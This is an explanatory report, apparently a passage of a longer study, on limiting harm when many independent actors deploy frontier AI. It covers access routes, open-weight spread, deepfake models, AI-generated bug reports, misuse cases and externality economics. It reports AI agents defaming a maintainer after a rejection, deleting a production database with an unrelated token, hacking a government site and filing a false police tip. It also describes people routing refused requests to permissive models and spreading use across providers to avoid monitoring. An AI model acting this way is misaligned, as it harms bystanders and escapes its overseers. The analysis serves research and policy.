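# Limiting harm to others when many independent actors can deploy frontier AI models

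## What is a shared-cost harm, and who can deploy a frontier model?

Companies, public bodies, small teams and private individuals can now each deploy a powerful AI model independently. The deployer keeps most of the gain, such as money, saved time or amusement, but much of any damage may fall on people who had no say in the decision. Research on how to limit that damage draws on accident law and the economics of pollution, and it depends on facts about how AI models spread and who can modify them.

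A small case from early 2026 illustrates most of the problem. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An AI agent, a program that lets a model act online for its user, submitted a code change to the project under the name MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh closed the request as routine. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him as saying that the project accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it. The agent then went through his earlier contributions and published an article accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that nobody claimed responsibility at first.

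The person behind the agent later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's explanation that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they supervised it with messages of five to ten words and did not read the article before it was published. The agent kept running for six days afterwards. The experiment took some model use and a little of the operator's attention, while Shambaugh suffered an attack on his name and had to investigate it himself.

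A model is a trained neural network. Its weights (or parameters) are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. The developer trains a model and decides how to release it. A deployer is anyone who puts a model to use on their own behalf, through somebody else's service or on their own machines. Rathbun's operator, for example, was a deployer without ever handling the model's weights. A modifier changes a model before using it or passing it on, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and change them.

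One organisation can hold several of these roles. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* describes a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of that agent.

An external cost is the part of an action's cost that the person acting does not bear. A shared-cost harm is damage from one deployer's choice that falls mostly on people who had no part in the choice, though real accidents tend to harm the deployer too. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent there ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the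 company's production database. PocketOS had chosen the agent and lost the data, so it bore most of the damage itself. Its customers presumably suffered too, but they had a contract with the company and could leave or bargain for better terms. Shambaugh had no such relationship with Rathbun's operator and did not know who the operator was.

### Routes of access

An independent actor can reach frontier or near-frontier capability in five main ways. These differ in price, but more in whether anyone else can see what the deployer is doing.

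| Route | What the deployer pays | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | A subscription or a charge per use; no hardware | The company that runs the service | That company, or a state with power over it |
| Developer's own fine-tuning service | A charge for training, then for use | The developer, including the training data | The developer |
| Third-party host of an open-weight model | A charge per use, or rent for computers | The host; usually not the developer | The host, until the customer moves elsewhere |
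| Downloaded weights | Usually nothing for the weights; hardware and electricity | The deployer | The deployer |
| Agent program | Often nothing for the program; the cost of the model behind it | The model's host sees requests, websites see actions | The user, the host, or a website on its own pages |

With a hosted service, the weights never leave the company's computers. Every request goes through the company, which can log it, refuse it or close the customer's account. This makes the company a gatekeeper, a party that can grant, restrict or withdraw access. Governments can also act through gatekeepers. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on overseas access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. A developer can also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did when it dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1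 Astra after its own tests found trouble keeping the model within the scope of its tasks.

However, each gatekeeper sees only its own traffic. Rathbun's operator said they switched between several models from several providers so that no one company had the full picture. Each company may have seen nothing worth stopping. Unless companies share what they see, the route with the most oversight on paper can therefore leave a deployer nearly as unobserved as someone working at home.

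A developer's fine-tuning service works in much the same way, except that the customer also uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) notes that such services can restrict and filter what customers do, while someone modifying downloaded weights bypasses these controls. It adds that the filters may be easy to get round. The developer can see the training data but may not recognise from it what the finished model will do.

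Third-party hosts run open-weight models for paying customers, and some also offer fine-tuning. Tinker, the fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, offers only open-weight models. Such hosts are becoming more important because of the size of the models. CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at about 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.56 terabytes, and notes that "open" no longer automatically means "local". A deployer who wants the strongest published weights will usually have to rent machines. The host can then observe something about the customer, though not much if the customer rents bare computers and installs the model alone. A customer turned away by one host can still get the same weights elsewhere.

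Once someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can no longer see how it is used or recall the copy, and anyone who modifies it can remove the developer's safeguards. Which models a deployer can run this way depends on their hardware. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, tracked fifteen notable releases between mid-June and mid-July 2026, ranging from 556 million to 952 billion parameters.

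Unlike the other routes on the list, an agent program contributes no model of its own and sits on top of one of the others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's government, describes how this works. Software around the model, called the harness, runs a loop in which the model's output gives the next step, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. Other software gives the model tools such as a browser or a memory. The loop lets a text generator open accounts, send messages and file forms.

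Reid and colleagues single out consumer agents such as OpenClaw, the program behind Rathbun, because their users "can self-approve use" with no risk or compliance department in between. They conclude that the technical barrier to deploying an agent is low for anyone. Giving Rathbun its combative style took no technical skill either. The operator wrote a short configuration file in plain English that called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down. Shambaugh found no sign of the elaborate prompts that people normally use to defeat a model's safeguards. Writing such a file does not make someone a modifier, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Browser agents also reach people who would never install OpenClaw. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* lists a feature of Google's Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser and a Chrome extension from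 Anthropic, all of which can click through websites and fill in forms.

### The scale of independent deployment

In 2023, it was still unclear whether fine-tuning would become cheap enough for outsiders to matter. Chan and colleagues collected reasons to think it would. One was low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added parameters. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of parameters to train about 10,000-fold, apparently without loss of performance. Combining it with quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the memory needed 15-fold. Other methods might let strangers pool their computers or merge models they had fine-tuned separately.

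Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that rules relying on the enormous computing power behind frontier models would weaken as models became smaller, easier to hide, easier to improve after training, trainable on scattered machines, and open. Kembery used an existing projection that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years to estimate that training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 might cost about $83 in 2029.

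Cheap fine-tuning has since become common. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models. Independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. The most popular starting point is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August report, which lists 151,448 Qwen derivatives (modified versions that others have uploaded), with 180 to 210 added each day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. An earlier Hugging Face table divides 134,553 Qwen derivatives by type. About 70% of them (94,320) are adapters, the small add-on files produced by low-rank adaptation and similar methods, so the technique on the 2023 list is now the normal way to change a model. Modifiers also build on one another's work. The third-largest source of derivatives, after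 Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed versions and builds ready for further fine-tuning.

Alibaba's own numbers are larger. Rai reports more than 3 billion downloads of the company's models in six months and over 300,000 derivatives, roughly twice the repository's August count. The same article gives 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, but those figures come from Hugging Face and cover 2026, so they may not count the same thing or cover the same period as Alibaba's.

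Download counts are a poor measure of the number of deployers. Automated systems repeatedly fetch the same files, and about half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the August report, finds that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. It also finds that 83% of all-time downloads are of models with under a billion parameters, few of which are near the frontier. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, and Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times that size. Large models do have users, though. Hugging Face cites an estimate that, among the ten most popular models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion.

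So Kembery's forecast has come true for small models, which very many people have and anyone can run and alter, but not for the most capable open-weight models, which have grown so large that most people need a hosting company to use them. None of these counts measures how many independent parties run a model close to the frontier, which is the number we would want.

### Harms that add up, and harms from a single act

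Some shared-cost harms come from many acts that each do little damage but add up to a lot. Spam and routine fraud are examples, as is the work of defending against them. Matplotlib was already coping with a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents before Rathbun appeared. Its rule requiring a human who understands the code was a response to that surge, and honest newcomers have to satisfy it too. Rare errors also add up. The law professor writing in PhillyVoice supposes that agents carry out a million tasks a day and go wrong once in 10,000. That makes about 100 mistakes a day, any of which could be a false report or a wrong benefits claim.

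Other harms need only one act, such as a cyberattack that disables a hospital network or the release of a pathogen. For these harms, having more deployers raises the chance that at least one of them tries. Chan and colleagues consider small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Easier fine-tuning does not change the groups' motives, but if a fine-tuned model can coach them, an attack becomes easier and more groups will find it worth attempting. Easier fine-tuning also helps defenders. Chan and colleagues judge that attackers gain more on balance, though with substantial uncertainty, and they thought the models of 2023 were of no use for coaching such an attack.

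The boundary is not always clear. Reid and colleagues point out that many instances of one agent design can share the same flaw, so a small error occurs in all of them at once. This suggests that a fault in a popular open-weight model could appear in thousands of its derivatives at the same time, if it survives fine-tuning.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Cumulative harm grows roughly with the number of acts, so a modest charge on each act reduces it without anyone having to catch particular offenders. One reader of Shambaugh's post suggested charging AI agents the equivalent of $100 for each code submission, which might well work if projects could tell agents from people. Such a charge does much less to limit harm from a pathogen, because the damage happens all at once and any useful measure has to be taken beforehand.

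Accidents also differ from misuse in that the deployer did not want the harm. During a routine test, for example, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a form for tips, and the model used it to send the police an invented eyewitness tip, which the police system flagged as spam. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention submitting a form. More careful instructions would probably have prevented the error, and a company that expects to pay for such errors has a reason to write them. Someone who intends harm has no such reason and will hide, so liability is a weak deterrent to misuse, and more depends on denying access or catching the attempt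 early.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent acted on its own or its operator directed it. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that Rathbun's agent wrote and published the article without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved and a person was pretending. He could see only the agent's public activity, and an operator who wanted to look careless rather than malicious would have given much the same account as Rathbun's operator did. Courts will face the same difficulty. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports that legal and technical experts at an October 2026 discussion in Washington said liability is hard to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, when several parties have modified an open model, or when nobody intended what the agent did.

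## What harm have independent deployers caused so far?

Most of the evidence on harm from independent deployers comes from counts of uploaded models, software maintainers who have to answer machine-written messages, and AI companies' published accounts of what banned customers did. These sources show plenty of damage, but they provide much weaker evidence about how much of it would have happened without AI.

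That difference is usually called marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other available tools. A fraudster who would otherwise have sent the same emails from a template does real harm with a model's help, but the model's marginal contribution is close to zero. Measuring marginal risk requires comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not, and few studies do this. The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. A new open-weight model may add very little risk if a similar one has been downloadable for months, even if language models as a class add a lot compared with a search engine. Each release in a series could therefore add little risk over the one before it, while the series as a whole made the world considerably more dangerous.

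### Deepfake models

The best count of a cumulative harm concerns image generators rather than frontier language models, though here too outside users fine-tune published weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined every model variant that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a repository popular with people who make AI images. An initial review showed that almost all of these variants produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers treated the tag as a marker for deepfake models. They found 34,439 such variants, which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times between Civitai's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

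Because the tag relies on uploaders' own labels, the team also labelled some variants by hand. They took 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out the little-used ones, and judged from each name and description whether the variant was meant to depict a real person. They found 2,083 that were, and 96% of those depicted women. All but 197 of the 2,083 were on Civitai. None of the descriptions mentioned the subject's consent. Not every subject was famous, and one person with the "Celebrity" tag had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

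About 80% of the "Celebrity" variants were adapters made by low-rank adaptation, the cheap fine-tuning method that Chan and colleagues had singled out in 2023. According to online guides, making one takes about 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. Of the 2,804 accounts that uploaded the variants, one uploaded 975 and almost half uploaded only one. Users could tip uploaders, but the tips totaled about $1,500, or less than five cents a variant, so most uploaders presumably weren't doing it for money.

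For ethical reasons, the researchers made no images with the models, so their study counts tools rather than harms. One download may lead to no images or to thousands. Hawkins and colleagues also cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of one. Those surveys do not show which tools the makers used.

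The study does not measure marginal risk either. People made fake nude pictures with Photoshop long before these models existed, and the study does not show how much harm the models added. Its closest evidence is that uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and that by December 44% of the Flux adapters newly uploaded to Civitai were deepfake models. This suggests that a better base model drew in people who had not bothered before. But uploads to the young, growing site were rising anyway, and the data don't separate the two effects.

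### Floods of machine-written reports

Curl has had a similar but better-documented problem to Matplotlib's trouble with coding agents. It is a free program and library for transferring data, used in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. His blog gives figures for what happened when outsiders began using AI to look for security flaws in curl.

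In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for each genuine security flaw they reported. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years slightly more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled and the share that were real fell below 5%. Writing a report with a chatbot takes a few minutes, but the security team may need hours to show that the flaw does not exist. Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports. He decided against charging people a fee to submit reports, similar to the $100 charge Shambaugh's reader proposed, because refunds and international payments would have made more work and a fee would have kept out some people with real findings.

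It is unclear how much of the flood the bounty caused. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, show that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same four quarters. Reports to curl dropped sharply after the bounty ended, but the project moved its reporting to another site at the same time, so some senders may not have known where to send their reports.

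The project returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without paying bounties, and in April Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the volume of reports had doubled again. Most of the reports were now good. Almost all showed signs of AI use, and 15 to 16% proved to be real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Stenberg had earlier wondered whether the 2025 results were poor because researchers had already found the easy flaws. The recovery makes that unlikely, and better tools seem a more natural explanation.

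Twice as many reports at three times the confirmation rate means roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix each month. There are also about 75% more reports that are not vulnerabilities, although more of these now point to a lesser bug. For each real vulnerability, somebody has to check the claim, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the finder. In a post that Willison (2026) shared in late May, Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving more than once a day, that a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and that his wife had for the first time raised concerns about his working hours.

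This case is hard to call harm, because the reports make curl safer for billions of people and no reporter did anything wrong. The flaws have been minor, with none rated high severity since October 2023. But a few maintainers, not the reporters, have to deal with the findings. Attackers can also run the same tools and exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. When Stenberg asked other projects on Mastodon whether they saw the same trend, people from 27 of them said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python. He called the poll unscientific, and people whose projects had not seen the trend had little reason to answer.

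### Misuse that AI companies have reported

The fullest accounts of harms that a single actor can cause come from companies that run hosted models, because they can read the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases below all involved its Claude models, and the amount of identifiable damage varies widely among them.

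| Customer | Use of Claude | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | Phishing, data theft, and agents that rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations and of over 300,000 identity records from a government authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-extortion collective | Finding leaked credentials, breaking in, copying databases | Theft of data from about 200 customers of one software provider, among other victims |
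| Dating-app studio in China | Over 4,700 invented personas that chatted with users as if human | At least 25,000 people in conversation with them over two weeks; no figure for money lost |
| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | None known; a test firing apparently failed |
| Probable consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | No count of people affected; the ban did not stop the system |

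Some of these customers worked for states, although "independent deployer" suggests small teams and private individuals. They still got access to the model in the ordinary ways, through accounts, resellers or stolen keys, and used it for their own purposes.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign, probably state-sponsored, whose operators used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. By then, anyone could download agent frameworks that supplied much of the necessary software. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Humans mostly chose the targets and reviewed the results.

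Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, which is how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This is the same idea as marginal risk, but there is no comparison group, so investigators see what an attacker did with Claude and have to guess what the attacker would have done without it. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts followed by demands for payment, so the marginal harm in that case is whatever the extra speed and reach added, which nobody has measured. The Russian group's self-repairing malware is a stronger example, because defenders used to gain time each time they detected a tool, while the attackers rebuilt it by hand.

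These cases don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic picked them as the most notable and novel it had seen. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works, since it sells the monitored service. But it reports failures that reflect badly on it. Its safeguards stopped many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all, and the dating-app personas stayed in character in nearly every exchange that investigators sampled, even with users who disclosed serious illness. Google's findings are similar. RTVI's *Хакеры всего за три месяца превратили ИИ в оружие глобального масштаба*, a Russian-language summary of a Google report from May 2026, describes criminal and state-linked hackers using commercial models on a large scale. One criminal group had come close to launching a mass exploitation campaign with a model's help.

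### Biological research, and a trial with novices

Anthropic's September disclosure also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. In all five, the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service and had disguised their location. One case began when a safety filter blocked a request involving a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a reselling platform with dozens of life-science researchers as customers. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send questions Claude would refuse to a more permissive model.

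In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept that researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. The three remaining cases were a grant application about weakening pox viruses and two projects on toxins. These went largely unhindered because the filters target known weapons and the projects could equally well lead to medicines.

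Nobody has reported an injury or a weapon from these cases. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. A search of 30 days of activity by institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outside readers cannot settle the disagreement.

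*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI models' advice helps people in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants in both groups worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that mimic the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols.

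The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. People with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of significance.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result if models truly doubled the odds of success. They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned. It estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the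 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have made success less likely. People with models also got further through the procedures, even when they did not finish, and outnumbered people without models at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

The trial probably understates the danger in some ways, because users had only four hours of training in prompting, 40% of them never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and the models are now more than a year old. It overstates the danger in other ways, since the laboratory came fully equipped and a real attacker would first have to obtain the materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the participants who had models lost some confidence in them over the eight weeks.

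This trial is the only evidence here designed to measure marginal risk. It measures how much mid-2025 language models as a class help beginners, compared with the internet. It does not measure what one more open-weight release would add when others are already available. It is also weak evidence about Anthropic's cases, which involved working scientists. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model may help them more than it helps beginners. The trial does fit one part of Chan and colleagues' argument about fine-tuning, that easier help leads more people to try, because participants with models were more likely to start the tasks.

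The catastrophe that most worries people, a large cyber, biological or chemical terror attack using AI, has not happened. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats it as still to come and makes nine predictions about how the first might occur. The lack of attacks so far is weak evidence about how likely one is. If attacks came at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4*r*), which drops to 5% when *r* is 0.75. Four years without an attack therefore rule out, at the usual 95% standard, only a rate above three attacks every four years. The rate is probably not steady, since the models keep improving.

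### Accidents with developers' own agents

Developers running their own models, rather than independent deployers, caused several of the best-known incidents of 2026, and outsiders bore the consequences of their mistakes. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Two other examples are the incident involving OpenAI's agent on the Australian government website and Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police.

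These are shared-cost harms, but limiting who outside the company may use a model would have prevented none of them, so they do not prove that the public cannot be trusted with agents. Still, if the company that knows a model best cannot keep its agents within bounds, a small firm running a similar agent in its spare time will probably not do better. Developers' accident rate does not carry over to independent deployers, though, because developers test models that nobody else has yet. Accidents known to come from independent deployers, such as Rathbun's article and the lost database at PocketOS, have so far been much smaller.

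### Harm that goes uncounted

Many victims never learn that AI was involved. The dating apps advertised their service as fully human, and curl's reporters rarely say which tool they used. Companies that know of misuse may not disclose it. Anthropic believed that no private company before it had published evidence of the possible use of its own platform for biological weapons, so any count would have missed cases on other platforms.

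Use on private machines is even harder to see. CBS News notes that Anthropic found the biological cases partly because its models run on a closed system it oversees. No company oversees downloaded models in this way, and copies with their refusals removed are easy to find. Hawkins and colleagues could count only public uploads, not the variants people trade in private groups or the images they make at home.

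Misuse of a downloaded model usually leaves no record, unlike misuse of a hosted one, so a simple tally of cases would make hosted models look more dangerous. Anthropic's own cases include activity it could not see. The chikungunya platform sent refused questions elsewhere, and Mali's surveillance system runs on local models. A Chinese military researcher who built targeting software with Claude also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network.

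Some evidence suggests that the hidden part was not very large, at least until recently. *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that some underground services claimed to offer criminals an independent model but relied on commercial platforms. Sellers with a good private alternative would have had little reason to do that. They may have switched since the largest open-weight models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, came out.

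## Why do independent deployers take more risk than they would choose together?

A deployer who decides alone weighs its gain against only the share of the expected damage that it will bear. For everyone the damage could reach as a whole, the deployment is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds all of the expected damage. If the gain is larger than the deployer's share but smaller than the total, the deployer goes ahead and the group loses. Economists made the same argument about pollution roughly a century ago.

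### A hundred deployers and one shared loss

Suppose *n* deployers split the cost of any accident evenly. Each year, a deployment earns its owner *g* and has a probability *p* of causing an accident that costs *L*. The expected damage is *pL*, and the deployer's share of it is *pL*/*n*. A deployer that considers only its own gains and losses therefore goes ahead if *g* > *pL*/*n*, although the group gains only if *g* > *pL*. As *n* grows, a smaller gain is enough for a deployer to go ahead.

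In a hypothetical group of 100 deployers, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident costing $20 billion. The expected damage from each deployment is $20 million a year, of which the deployer bears $0.2 million. Eighty of the deployers gain $10 million a year from deploying, and the other twenty gain $50 million. Both gains far exceed $0.2 million, so all 100 deploy. Together they gain $1.8 billion a year and lose $2 billion on average, leaving them $200 million a year worse off than if nobody had deployed. If only the twenty with large gains deployed, the group would gain $1 billion a year, lose $400 million on average, and come out $600 million ahead.

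| Who deploys | Each of the eighty | Each of the twenty | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | −$10m | +$30m | −$200m |
| Only the twenty | −$4m | +$46m | +$600m |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone, including the eighty who hold back, does better when only the twenty deploy than when all 100 do. But each of the eighty is $9.8 million better off deploying than holding back, whatever the others do, so an unenforced agreement will fail. The eighty would prefer a complete ban, and they have the votes for one. To get them to agree that only the twenty deploy, the twenty would have to pay each of them at least $4 million, which they can easily afford. "What they would choose together" here means the arrangement with the largest total gain, which may require such payments.

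The example is too favorable to real deployers in one respect, because it assumes they suffer all of the damage themselves. If three-quarters of each loss fell on outsiders instead, the expected damage to the deployers as a group would be only $5 million per deployment, and even a perfectly enforced agreement among them would let all 100 go ahead. They would gain $1.3 billion a year and outsiders would lose $1.5 billion. A trade association of AI deployers could therefore prevent the harm its members do to one another without preventing most of the harm they do to outsiders. A deployer too poor to pay its share of a large loss has even less reason to hold back.

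Deployers also take too little care. Suppose each of the 100 could halve its accident risk by spending $1 million a year on better monitoring. Each deployer's monitoring would save the group $10 million a year but save that deployer only $0.1 million, so none would buy it. If all 100 did, the group would go from losing $200 million a year under universal deployment to gaining $700 million. Keeping out the eighty would then add only $80 million. So where cheap precautions exist, getting deployers to take them can matter more than deciding who may deploy.

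### Well-meaning deployers who misjudge the risk

Everyone in this example is selfish and knows the true odds. The agents in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) care only about the common good, but they have to estimate whether an initiative would be good or bad overall, and their estimates contain random errors. Any one of them can carry out the initiative without the others' consent. A harmful initiative therefore goes ahead if even one agent overestimates its value enough, which means the outcome for everyone depends on the most optimistic estimate.

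Let *V* be the true value of the initiative and *F* the cumulative distribution of the errors in the agents' estimates. One agent correctly judges a harmful initiative to be harmful with probability *F*(−*V*), so with *N* independent agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents, 97% with twenty, and nearly 100% with 100. This happens even though the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

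One example Bostrom and colleagues give is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know its mechanism. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine that opposed nuclear secrecy, worked it out and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

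Well-meaning deployers would do much better in the 100-deployer example than selfish ones. Suppose each counts the full $20 million of expected damage but misjudges the net value of its deployment by a random amount, typically around $10 million. About 13 of the eighty would then deploy by mistake, and the group would gain roughly $470 million a year instead of $600 million. The loss grows only in proportion to the number of deployers who make mistakes.

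Harm is not proportional to the number of developers who act when a single act does all the damage. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is such an act, since one release is enough to make the model available to everyone, and other developers' restraint no longer helps. Applying the paper to AI is an analogy, since its own examples are things like gene drives, leaked documents and cooling the planet with sulphate aerosols. The analogy also assumes that developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated. That makes it less likely that one developer alone is too optimistic, but more likely that they are all wrong at once.

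Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less readily, to the point where the bias disappears. They can share evidence and discuss it, but that can be slow, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. An agent can also correct for the bias without talking to anyone, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids below its own estimate because the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated most. The agent can ask what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and declined. In their worked case, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, two agents should each act only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four agents only if it is more than 1.

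By the same arithmetic, requiring unanimous approval for each deployment would replace the bias toward risk with a bias toward caution. If any member of a group can block a good initiative, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council veto as an example, though they presume that some vetoes reflect national interests instead of honest disagreement about the common good.

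Experience corrects misjudgments slowly when accidents are rare. With all 100 deployers active, the chance of a year with no accident is about 90%, and the chance of ten such years in a row is 37%. Deployers could easily conclude that the danger was exaggerated. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this effect in people who rely on AI in place of their own reasoning. They estimate the risk of a crisis from how often crises have happened, so each quiet period makes them rely on AI more while the true risk rises. Meng assumes this learning rule and notes that fully informed, rational people would not necessarily follow it.

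### When one deployer's safety depends on the others

In the 100-deployer example, each deployer's best choice is the same whatever the others do. That changes when harm can spread from one firm to another. Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) starts with airline security, where an airline that screens its own passengers' bags carefully can still take on a dangerous bag from a careless airline. Protection is worth less to a firm when other firms are unprotected, because the harm may reach it anyway.

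Suppose an unprotected firm has a probability *p* of a break-in each year through its own systems, and each unprotected neighbour passes on a break-in with probability *q*. A firm can suffer the loss *L* at most once a year, so protecting itself helps only in years when no neighbour passes on a break-in. With *k* unprotected neighbours, protection is therefore worth *pL*(1 − *q*)^*k*. Take 100 firms, with *p* = 10%, *q* = 1% and *L* = $10 million, and suppose protection costs $0.5 million. If all the others protect themselves, protection is worth $1 million and each firm buys it. If none of them do, protection is worth about $0.37 million and no firm buys it, even though each faces a two-in-three chance of a loss every year.

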